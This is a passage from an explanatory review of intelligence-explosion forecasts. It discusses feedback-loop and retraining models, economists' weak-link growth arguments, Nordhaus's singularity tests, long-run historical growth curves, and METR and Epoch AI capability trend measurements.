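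The third phase depends on the assumptions that generation time has a floor and that every generation improves on the last by about the same percentage. If each loop added only a fixed amount, growth at the floor would be linear, and if the percentage gains kept rising, growth would stay super-exponential, although without a singularity. Ord calls constant percentage gains "quite plausible" but does not derive them from a model of research. In the worked example, a one-month loop brings the same 50% gain as a three-month loop, so research has to become three times as productive per month, even though the easiest ideas are already gone. Only a strong software loop could achieve this, so the floor limits the pace of an explosion but does not show that one will happen.

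### How long each loop takes

The delays that Ord and Forethought report range from seconds to decades.

| Improvement | What has to happen before AI benefits | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Better scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) | AI rewrites the software | Seconds |
| Fine-tuning | Developers train an existing model further | Days to months |
| A new frontier model | Developers train it from scratch | About 3 months |
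| New chip technology | Factories install it and print a stock of chips | Many months |
| More chips | Companies build new factories | Years |
| A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography (today's most advanced process for printing chips) | Engineers develop a new technology | Decades |

The improvements with the shortest delays cannot go far alone. An AI could redesign its own scaffolding thousands of times a day, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model inside stays the same. Forethought expects developers to start with the fastest loops and move to slower ones as these stop yielding gains, for example to chip designs that existing factories can print without refitting. Developers would also try to shorten the delays, for instance by finding quicker ways to build factories.

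A long delay limits how fast a loop can drive growth. If robots and factories took two years to double their own number, that loop by itself would produce growth of 41% a year. An explosion within months would therefore depend most on the loop through training new models.

The training delay has been getting longer. Epoch AI analysed 38 large language models released after 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out, and found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year. Developers chose longer runs to get more computation out of their chips, but the longer a run takes, the more outdated its algorithms and chips are by the time it finishes. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year and that the computation a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold, so runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile.

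The same reasoning suggests that training runs would become shorter in an explosion. The length of the longest worthwhile run is one divided by the combined growth rate of algorithms and chips. That rate is about 1.4 a year in continuous terms, which gives 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the limit would fall to about one month, and a developer who still trained for nine months would end up with a badly outdated model.

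Release dates offer a rougher indication of generation times. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted the main text and reasoning models from seven companies and found that the average gap between consecutive releases by any of them fell from 38 days in 2023 to 14 days in 2025. The 24 releases in 2025 average about one per company every three and a half months, and a release can be an existing model with further training. The figures are therefore weak evidence that generation times are falling.

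### Does retraining from scratch block acceleration?

Davidson concludes that the need to retrain AI models would slow the acceleration of software progress but not prevent it. Forethought published this analysis as *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that Davidson describes as rough. It addresses the objection that software progress could not accelerate for long if every new generation takes three months to train.

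The main argument divides each cycle into two steps, improving the software and retraining the model. Davidson's best guess is that, ignoring retraining, software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. Five doublings correspond to a p of 1.2. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, retraining must also take half as long. Developers can achieve that by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computation, in half the time, instead of training a smarter one. The pace then doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so p falls to about 1.17 and acceleration takes about 20% longer.

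Retraining matters more when acceleration would otherwise be extreme. If one doubling of efficiency were enough to double the pace without retraining, retraining would raise the requirement to two doublings, and p would fall from 2 to 1.5.

A second model gives a much longer delay. It assumes that AI takes over the research suddenly, when software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025 but a training run still takes 100 days. Half of the compute then goes to research and half to continuously retraining the AI. The table gives the number of months until the equations reach infinity.

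| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 30 days | With retraining, first run 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. The 20% figure is much lower because it is for a scenario in which developers shorten their training runs step by step as progress speeds up, so the runs are already short by the time automation is complete. The size of the delay therefore depends largely on how suddenly automation arrives. Forethought concludes that a software explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training times fall beforehand or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large.

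Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, also regard months-long training as a bottleneck that might be worked around. Ord discusses one possible workaround, in which each generation of AI makes training a little faster for the next.

### How low the floor could be

Both of Forethought's calculations reach infinity because nothing in them stops the delay from shrinking. In the first, training time keeps halving, and in the second, the model trains continuously and never has to start again. Ord expects training time to stop falling at some point. Forethought and Ord therefore disagree about how short training time can get, and Forethought's figures indicate how much that matters.

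If each halving of training time takes six software doublings, cutting it from three months to one month takes about 9.5 doublings, or a 700-fold gain in efficiency. Cutting it to one day takes about 39 doublings, a gain of roughly 5 × 10^11, which is about half of the 10^12 that Forethought considers physically possible for software. A one-month floor on training time would therefore end the acceleration early. If the floor were one day, software would approach its physical limit at about the same time as training time reached the floor. Forethought used a different method to estimate the theoretical top speed of AI progress and also got a doubling of effective training compute every day or so, compared with every three months in recent years.

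No one has measured the minimum time round the loop. Training time can fall a long way if developers accept smaller runs or spread them over more chips, and much of the gain from better prompts, tools and fine-tuning requires no new run at all. But spreading training over ever more chips may become less efficient, and Forethought warns that retraining would then slow an intelligence explosion much more. A minimum between a day and a month seems reasonable, though a month would end acceleration early and a day would barely affect it.

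Measurements of capability alone will not show in advance whether growth will explode, because the integral and the theorem both depend on the entire future path of growth. The rule that growth explodes when loop strength exceeds one describes only conditions at a particular moment, and a loop can meet that condition for years before reaching the floor on its generation time. Ord counts a value above one as limited evidence for an explosion and recommends also tracking how quickly, and how far, generation times can fall. He suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

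In an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord said that AI improving itself would probably not set off an intelligence explosion (Wiblin, 2026). A bounded rate could still be drastic. In the worked example, fitting three years of progress at the original pace into each year is enough to produce 130-fold yearly growth. A tenfold speed-up would raise the yearly improvement in algorithms, which Epoch AI estimates is threefold, to 3^10, or about 59,000-fold. Growth would still be exponential, with a doubling every 23 days. Ord adds that faster progress widens the gap between the leading AI company and a rival a few months behind. In the worked example, a company three months behind has a model two thirds as good as the leader's at the original pace, and less than a third as good at the floor.

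A government could also set a floor on the time round the loop by law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a waiting period before a new frontier model may help to build its successor. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), the proposed law would set the wait at 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic, which Amodei heads, has adopted its own 14-day wait. Added to the one-month floor in the worked example, a 14-day wait would reduce growth from 130-fold to about 28-fold a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce it to between three- and fivefold. The real effect would probably be smaller, because developers could keep improving their algorithms with the older model during the wait, making each new generation a larger step.

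## The case that growth stays close to a steady exponential

Many economists expect economic growth to stay near its present rate for decades, however fast AI itself improves. They start from the fact that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, through the arrival of electric lighting, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Some of these inventions also made researchers more productive, so the economy already had feedback loops of the kind that AI might strengthen. Yet Jones remarks, in a passage reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), that none of them seems to have changed the long-run growth rate. The post, by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, suggests that the US may have needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2%.

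The economists' case is mainly about economic output. AI capability could accelerate without economic growth accelerating if AI research had fewer bottlenecks than the production of everything else.

### Why research gets harder

In a set of slides, Jones (2025) writes economic growth as research productivity multiplied by research effort. If research productivity falls by half, effort has to double to keep growth steady.

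Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) measured both factors in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They estimated research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, and research productivity by dividing the growth rate of a technology by that effort. They found that research productivity was falling almost everywhere they looked, which included the whole US economy, computer chips, crop yields, medical research and individual firms. Across the economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year.

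Research productivity fell even faster for chips, by about 7% a year, but chip density rose five times as fast. In the wider economy, research productivity fell by 5% a year while overall productivity grew by less than 2%, so β is about 3 for the economy as a whole but only about 0.2 for chips. Each doubling of chip density therefore made the next one about 15% harder, while a doubling of productivity in the whole economy makes the next one about eight times as hard.

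With a β of 3, 2% growth requires research effort to grow by 6% a year. Countries have managed this by educating more people and moving more of them into research, but the share of the population that does research cannot rise forever. Jones calls this a "Red Queen" theory, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in place. AI could then keep growth from slowing without speeding it up.

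*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a GPT-4-era post on the blog Am I Stronger Yet?, makes a similar argument about AI's own development. In its example, a company that spends $10 million a year on manufacturing spends $5 million on research that makes the process 3% more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the company needs more than 16 years to recover the money, and the savings cannot pay for an accelerating series of improvements. The post concedes that AI could at some point speed up its own progress, but says self-improvement might only prolong the existing pace, much as extreme ultraviolet lithography has helped chip density keep rising without making it rise faster.

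Diminishing returns alone do not rule out acceleration, since Davidson and colleagues already account for them in calculating the 13% automation threshold. The economists' case depends mostly on tasks in which AI is a poor substitute for people.

### Weak links

The idea of weak links in production owes much to the economist Michael Kremer, whose 1993 "O-ring theory" is named after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The failure of one cheap part destroyed the shuttle, even though other parts worked well. A single weak link can hold back many kinds of production, though usually less dramatically. In research, Jones observes, computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

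Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They modeled production as a set of tasks that machines gradually take over. In their model, growth could explode if machines did every task in producing both goods and ideas, but until then the tasks left to people could hold it back.

How much they hold it back depends on σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution between tasks. For equally weighted tasks, output is

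Y = (average of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done. If σ is one half, this simplifies to

1/Y = average of 1/Yᵢ

Suppose there are ten tasks and each starts at 1, so that Y is also 1. If machines make nine of them free and unlimited, their terms fall to zero, the average falls from 1 to 0.1, and output rises to 10. Output then stops rising, because the nine tasks have nothing more to contribute. Most of the gain comes early. Making the nine tasks ten times as abundant raises output 5.3-fold, and making them 100 times as abundant raises it 9.2-fold.

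The tenfold limit holds only if the last task gets no more labour than before. If everyone who did the other nine tasks moved to the last one, it would have ten times as many workers and output would reach 100 times its original level. Growth would still stop there unless people became better at the last task.

Jones and Tonetti derive a general formula for these one-off gains. If tasks that account for a share s of income become free and unlimited, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

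(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table applies this formula to software, which accounts for about 2% of US output, and to cognitive work, for which Jones and Tonetti assume a share of one third. The last row is the ten-task example.

| What becomes free and unlimited | Output gain at σ = 0.3 | Output gain at σ = 0.5 | Output gain at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | 19% | 50% | 3.4-fold |
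| Nine tenths of all tasks | 2.7-fold | 10-fold | 1,000-fold |

If σ were one, making software free would be enough to make output infinite, so the economists' case depends on how strong the evidence is that σ is well below one.

Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3. They cite an analysis of many earlier studies that puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat all of these as upper limits for σ, because the estimates include substitution that happens when firms hand new tasks to machines, whereas σ covers only substitution while the division of tasks stays the same.

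Their other evidence comes from computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing power were a good substitute for other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their income on it as it got cheaper. The share of US business income that goes to computers did rise in the late 1990s, from 3.7% to 4.3%, but it has since fallen to 3.0% because computing became so cheap that its total value shrank relative to everything else.

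Unlike earlier computers, AI may be able to decide which matrix to invert. In the model, this would let machines take over more of the tasks but would not raise σ. How quickly machines take over those tasks is a separate question.

### Simulated growth paths

Before simulating the future, Jones and Tonetti estimated how much automation had contributed to past growth. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list at least 100 essential tasks in a sector and judge how far machines had taken over each one over time. By this estimate, machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs.

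If businesses had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of the productivity growth of the next 73 years. Existing machines would have kept improving, but the tasks people still did would increasingly have limited output. This supports the weak-link view of the past and means that automation had been driving growth for decades without making it accelerate.

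Jones and Tonetti call their measurement "heroic", and their results depend heavily on it. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, the minimum gap in productivity growth would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1.

The simulations add a feedback loop in which automation raises output, higher output pays for more research, and research leads to more automation. In one version, AI continues the pattern of US private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

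| | AI continues past patterns | Whole economy improves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of machines over people in productivity growth | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Initial growth in income per person | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | above 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Long run, if the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero | 19% a year | infinite income before 2060 |
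| Long run, if 3% of tasks always need people | 0.5% a year | 0.5% a year |

Even in the slower version, the growth rate keeps rising for at least 50 years, so growth is not strictly exponential. But the rate rises by only half a percentage point in that time, and income per person in 2060 is just 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth. Jones and Tonetti put this figure at 19% in an earlier version of the paper, so the numbers are still changing.

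Long-run growth depends on whether people keep any essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti give the examples of running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. If a few such tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which the simulations set at 0.5% a year. But in the version of the simulations that continues past patterns, the growth paths with and without such tasks look the same for the next 75 years. Data from the coming decades would therefore be of little use in telling which path the economy was on.

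Jones also co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which covers a wider range of possibilities, with modest, substantial and extreme scenarios up to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030.

### How fast machines would have to take over the remaining tasks

Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough. The equations in Jones and Tonetti's paper can be used to work out roughly how fast that is. Let x be the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g the yearly growth in people's productivity at their own tasks. If capital's share of income is stable and nothing else affects productivity,

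growth in income per person = g + x/(1 − σ)

When machines take over half of the remaining human tasks, there are fewer weak links and twice as many people to work on each. With σ at 0.3, this raises income per person 2.7-fold. Growth is exponential if every such halving takes the same time, and it accelerates only if the halvings get faster, which requires x to rise.

Jones and Tonetti's figures imply that x, the rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks, was fairly steady between 1950 and 2023, at about 1.7% a year. At that rate, the human share halves every 41 years and automation adds 2.4 percentage points to yearly growth. Growth may have stayed steady while machines did more and more of the work because they took over about the same fraction of the remaining tasks each year.

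The equation also gives a rough estimate of how much automation faster growth would require. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even the fast scenario, which it reports as reaching 13% growth by 2040, is too slow. It predicts at least 30% by then because it expects automation to happen earlier than Jones considers. With σ at 0.3, growth of 30% a year would require machines to take over about a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year, 12 times the historical rate. That seems extreme for the whole economy, but less so for work done on computers.

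The rise in x could also sustain itself. In the simulations, research receives a fixed share of output, so research effort grows at the same rate as total output, G. The strength of the whole loop is the growth in income per person that this research brings about, divided by G. It exceeds one when

x > (1 − σ) × (G − g)

With σ at 0.3, G at 3% and g at 0.5%, the threshold is 1.75% a year. The historical rate of 1.7% is just below it, so a tiny error in the estimates could turn a long-run growth rate of 19% into an explosion. This sensitivity makes the model a poor guide to the distant future, but it matters much less for the next few decades, because a loop with a strength close to one changes growth very slowly. Even in the computer-industry version, where x starts at about 4% and the loop has a strength of about two, the explosion doesn't happen until almost 2060.

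With σ below one, even fast automation leads to a singularity only if the human share of tasks, including those in ordinary production, shrinks to zero by some finite date. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research would speed up the transformation but might not cause it alone.

AI research has weak links too, and computing power for experiments may be one of them. But AI research involves far fewer kinds of tasks than the economy does, and most of them are done on computers. Machines could therefore take over its last human tasks many years before those in nursing or construction. This makes the economists' case weaker for AI capability than for economic output.

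Economists disagree more about how capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it will arrive. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that most of the disagreement among the experts they surveyed came from different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI. Better forecasts of AI capability would therefore leave much of that disagreement unresolved.

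### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

If growth were about to explode, economic statistics might already show signs of it. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for them in US data up to about 2015. He defined the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year.

The tests come from a model in which information technology can replace labour fairly easily. In one simulation, the elasticity of substitution is 1.25, the number of workers stays constant and capital becomes 10% more productive every year. Capital then receives a growing share of income, and growth speeds up because the economy can produce more capital but not more workers. The acceleration is slow at first, but growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages also rise faster and faster, despite labour's shrinking share of income.

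| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above one) | Elasticity close to one | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth rises | Growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative | – |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive | About 2100 |
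| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative | – |
| Information technology makes up a rising share of capital | Rising, mainly because of software and other intellectual property | Positive | More than a century away |
| Statistics miss productivity gains that show up in other industries | No broad acceleration outside information technology | Negative | – |

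In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. Nordhaus extrapolated the dates by extending the recent trend in capital's share until it reached that level.

Nordhaus also tested whether consumers spend a growing share of their income on the goods whose prices fall fastest. If they did, fast-improving industries would come to dominate the economy and raise its growth rate. Across 89 categories of consumer spending since 1929, the share spent on such goods instead tended to fall slightly, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1% a year. Information technology was an exception, as its share rose while its prices fell.

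Jones and Tonetti's figures partly update Nordhaus's analysis, published in final form in 2021. Capital's share of income in US private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, as the singularity model predicts, but at that pace it would not reach 80% until about 2120. Contrary to the model, the share of income that goes to computers has fallen. This measure differs from information technology's share of capital, but its decline is consistent with Nordhaus's finding that computer hardware had become a smaller part of the capital stock.

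The tests are better at detecting an acceleration that has already reached the whole economy than at predicting one. Nordhaus's own simulation was heading for a singularity from the beginning, but for decades it would have failed a simple check for very fast growth. The tests also use data from before AI could do much research or office work. They are good evidence that earlier information technology did not cause a growth explosion. The projected dates deserve less weight, because extending a trend in a straight line rules out the acceleration that Nordhaus was looking for.

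## Has growth been faster than exponential so far?

World output has grown faster than exponentially over the past ten thousand years, but growth in the richest countries has hardly sped up since the late nineteenth century. The main measures of AI capability have risen faster since about 2024, and it is not yet clear whether they are still accelerating.

### Population and output over the long run

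Kremer explained the long acceleration in *Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990* (1993). For most of history, better technology fed more people without making them much richer, so population size roughly tracked the level of technology. A larger population also has more ideas, which everyone else can copy, so technology improves faster. Together, these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which is the growth equation with p = 2.

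Kremer compared the model with estimates of world population over the last million years. Ord notes that the growth rate was roughly proportional to the population at the time. The annual growth rate was higher by about half a percentage point for each additional billion people.

A second test compared regions separated around 10,000 BC, when rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa. If larger populations produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa had nearly five people per square kilometre, the Americas had about 0.4, Australia had about 0.03, and the population of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out.

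The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had already fitted almost the same curve to two thousand years of population estimates. Their article's title, *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* (1960), gives the date on which the curve reaches infinity. That date has passed, and the population is about 8.3 billion. At that size, Kremer's relationship implies growth of more than 4% a year, but the actual rate is below 1%.

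The economist Robin Hanson described the same history as a few long periods of exponential growth in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He assembled a two-million-year series for world output and fitted combinations of exponential curves to it. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. Growth in each new period was more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before. Another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to 9 to 16 days. Hanson thought the data "weakly" suggested that this could happen within a century.

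The world economy has yet to reach the growth rate that Hanson's fit gives for industry, a doubling every 6.3 years, or almost 12% a year. In the fit, industry was still taking over from farming in 2000, so growth should have kept rising towards that rate. Instead, it has stayed near 3%, a doubling roughly every 23 years.

David Roodman returned to a smooth curve in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He used estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and added random shocks to the hyperbolic growth equation, which let him calculate a range of future paths and how surprising each past observation was. In the best fit, each doubling of output raised the growth rate by about 46%, so p was about 1.55. The median path reached infinity in 2047.

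That date is hard to reconcile with recent growth. In the equation without shocks, the time left before the singularity is 1/((p − 1) × growth rate). For output to reach infinity in 2047, growth in 2019 would have had to be about 6.5% a year. The actual rate was about 3%, which would put the singularity around 2080 under the same equation.

### How much the historical record can show

The oldest figures are close to guesswork. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane titled a 2023 article *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World for the Past Two Thousand Years*. Kremer took most of his population figures after 10,000 BC from a single atlas of population history. Estimates of early output are no more reliable, because researchers mostly multiply these population figures by an assumed income per person close to subsistence. Roodman's and Kremer's curves therefore depend on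 much of the same evidence.

Even large errors in the early population estimates would not remove the acceleration in growth. The atlas puts world population at about 4 million in 10,000 BC and 170 million in AD 1, which implies a doubling about every 1,800 years. If the first figure were four times too high or too low, the doubling time would still be between about 1,300 and 3,000 years. In the twentieth century, the population doubled in about 40 years.

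Errors of this size matter much more for the shape of the curve. A smooth hyperbola requires the growth rate to have risen gradually throughout the farming era, whereas in Hanson's account it stayed roughly constant until industry arrived. Choosing between them requires reliable growth rates from thousands of years ago. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel found little good evidence for a steady rise before the Industrial Revolution. A few jumps in the growth rate would fit the record about as well, but there have been too few to predict the next one.

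The smooth curve also fits poorly in the period with the best data. Growth in US income per person has stayed near 2% a year since 1870, even though population and technology have grown greatly. The usual explanation is that births stopped rising with income. Until the nineteenth century, higher output meant more surviving children and, eventually, more people to have ideas. As countries became richer, families began to have fewer children. World population growth peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since more than halved.

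This broke the loop from output to people to ideas and back to output. The historical record is therefore weak evidence that today's economy is heading for a singularity. It is better evidence that growth can accelerate for a very long time if rising output keeps adding researchers. AI could restore that link, since income can buy more AI systems to do research.

### METR's time horizons

Data on AI capability are far more precise than estimates of ancient populations, but they cover only a few years. The best-known series comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR measures each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

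Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method. METR designed 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, each with a program that checks the answer. Professional engineers attempt the tasks against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks, it uses an expert's estimate because it has no valid measurement. AI models then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

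log(chance of success / chance of failure) = α − β × log₂(human time)

Here α is the model's ability and β is how quickly tasks become harder as they get longer. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model is as likely to succeed as to fail. If doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success, for example, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed on a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks. The horizon does not measure how long the AI works, since models usually finish much faster than people.

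According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the first results, published in March 2025, showed a smooth exponential trend, with a doubling about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives separate figures for 2024 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest estimate, a doubling about every 3.6 months.

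| Date of estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019–2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| August 2025 | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| August 2025 | 2025 up to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | latest trend | 3.6 months (110 days) | 10-fold |

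The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. At the original rate of one doubling every seven months, they would have reached only about seven hours.

The length of the time horizon is much less certain than its growth rate. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 3 hours to just over 12. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate.

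The choice of tasks has a larger effect. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because the estimates for older models went down and those for recent ones went up. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. If it overestimated how long people would take on the others, the recent speed-up is partly an error. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had recruited stronger engineers for the harder tasks, which could also bias the results.

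The trend also applies specifically to checkable tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend implies. Rapid growth on checkable tasks may therefore overstate how fast AI is becoming useful in research.

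### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark stops being informative once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, so no single benchmark covers many years of progress. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, such that the gap between the two predicts the model's score. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that were tested on both benchmarks.

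The ECI has no natural unit, so GPT-5, which scores 150, is not 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 130. Gaining a given number of points multiplies the odds of success on a typical question by a fixed factor. A steady rise in the ECI is therefore comparable to exponential growth in the time horizon, and acceleration means gaining more points each year than the year before.

In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year since then. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the question more thoroughly, using the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test in which models have five attempts to write working machine-learning code. Epoch AI fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early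 data in each series and used each curve to predict scores over the next six months. It then repeated this with more data.

Three of the four series, all except WeirdML, had clearly sped up. Two separate straight lines predicted those three best, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for all other models. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But several curves that keep bending upwards predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. It also cautions that the three series focus on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use them for training.

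More recently, METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and studied an internal version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That would be a second acceleration, after the one that came with reasoning models.

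The size of this second acceleration depends on which models are in the data. With models from all developers, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

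### How the measure affects the shape

Whether progress looks exponential can depend on the unit. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating for players. Elo is logarithmic, so every 120 points gained doubles a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent. A program that gains 120 points a year therefore improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in odds. Both descriptions are correct, and neither is a more natural way to measure progress in chess.

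Taking a logarithm can turn super-exponential growth into exponential growth, or exponential growth into a straight line. It cannot remove a singularity, because if a quantity goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm. Ord concludes that the choice between a measure and its logarithm affects whether growth counts as super-exponential, but not whether it has a singularity.

Reliability has a maximum of 100%. Ord points out that the time horizon resembles the average time a machine runs before it fails, which goes to infinity as reliability approaches that maximum. Suppose an AI is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour of a task, and that this hourly chance starts at 10% and falls by one percentage point a month.

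| Months elapsed | Chance of a fatal mistake per hour | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 6.6 hours |
| 5 | 5% | 13.5 hours |
| 8 | 2% | 34 hours |
| 9 | 1% | 69 hours |
| 10 | 0% | infinite |

Reliability improves at a constant pace, yet the horizon doubles faster and faster and reaches a singularity after ten months. The horizon becomes infinite only because the AI has stopped making mistakes on this kind of task. Ord adds that the AI could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples, and that other systems could be far more capable.

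A related note for METR (2026), written by one of the time-horizon method's main authors, argues that the horizon will eventually have to grow super-exponentially, because an AI that can do everything people can should have an infinite horizon. Such acceleration could come from the measure, so it would not by itself show that AI was speeding up its own development.

The scale can also hide acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each METR task is for AI and compared this with how long the task takes people. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

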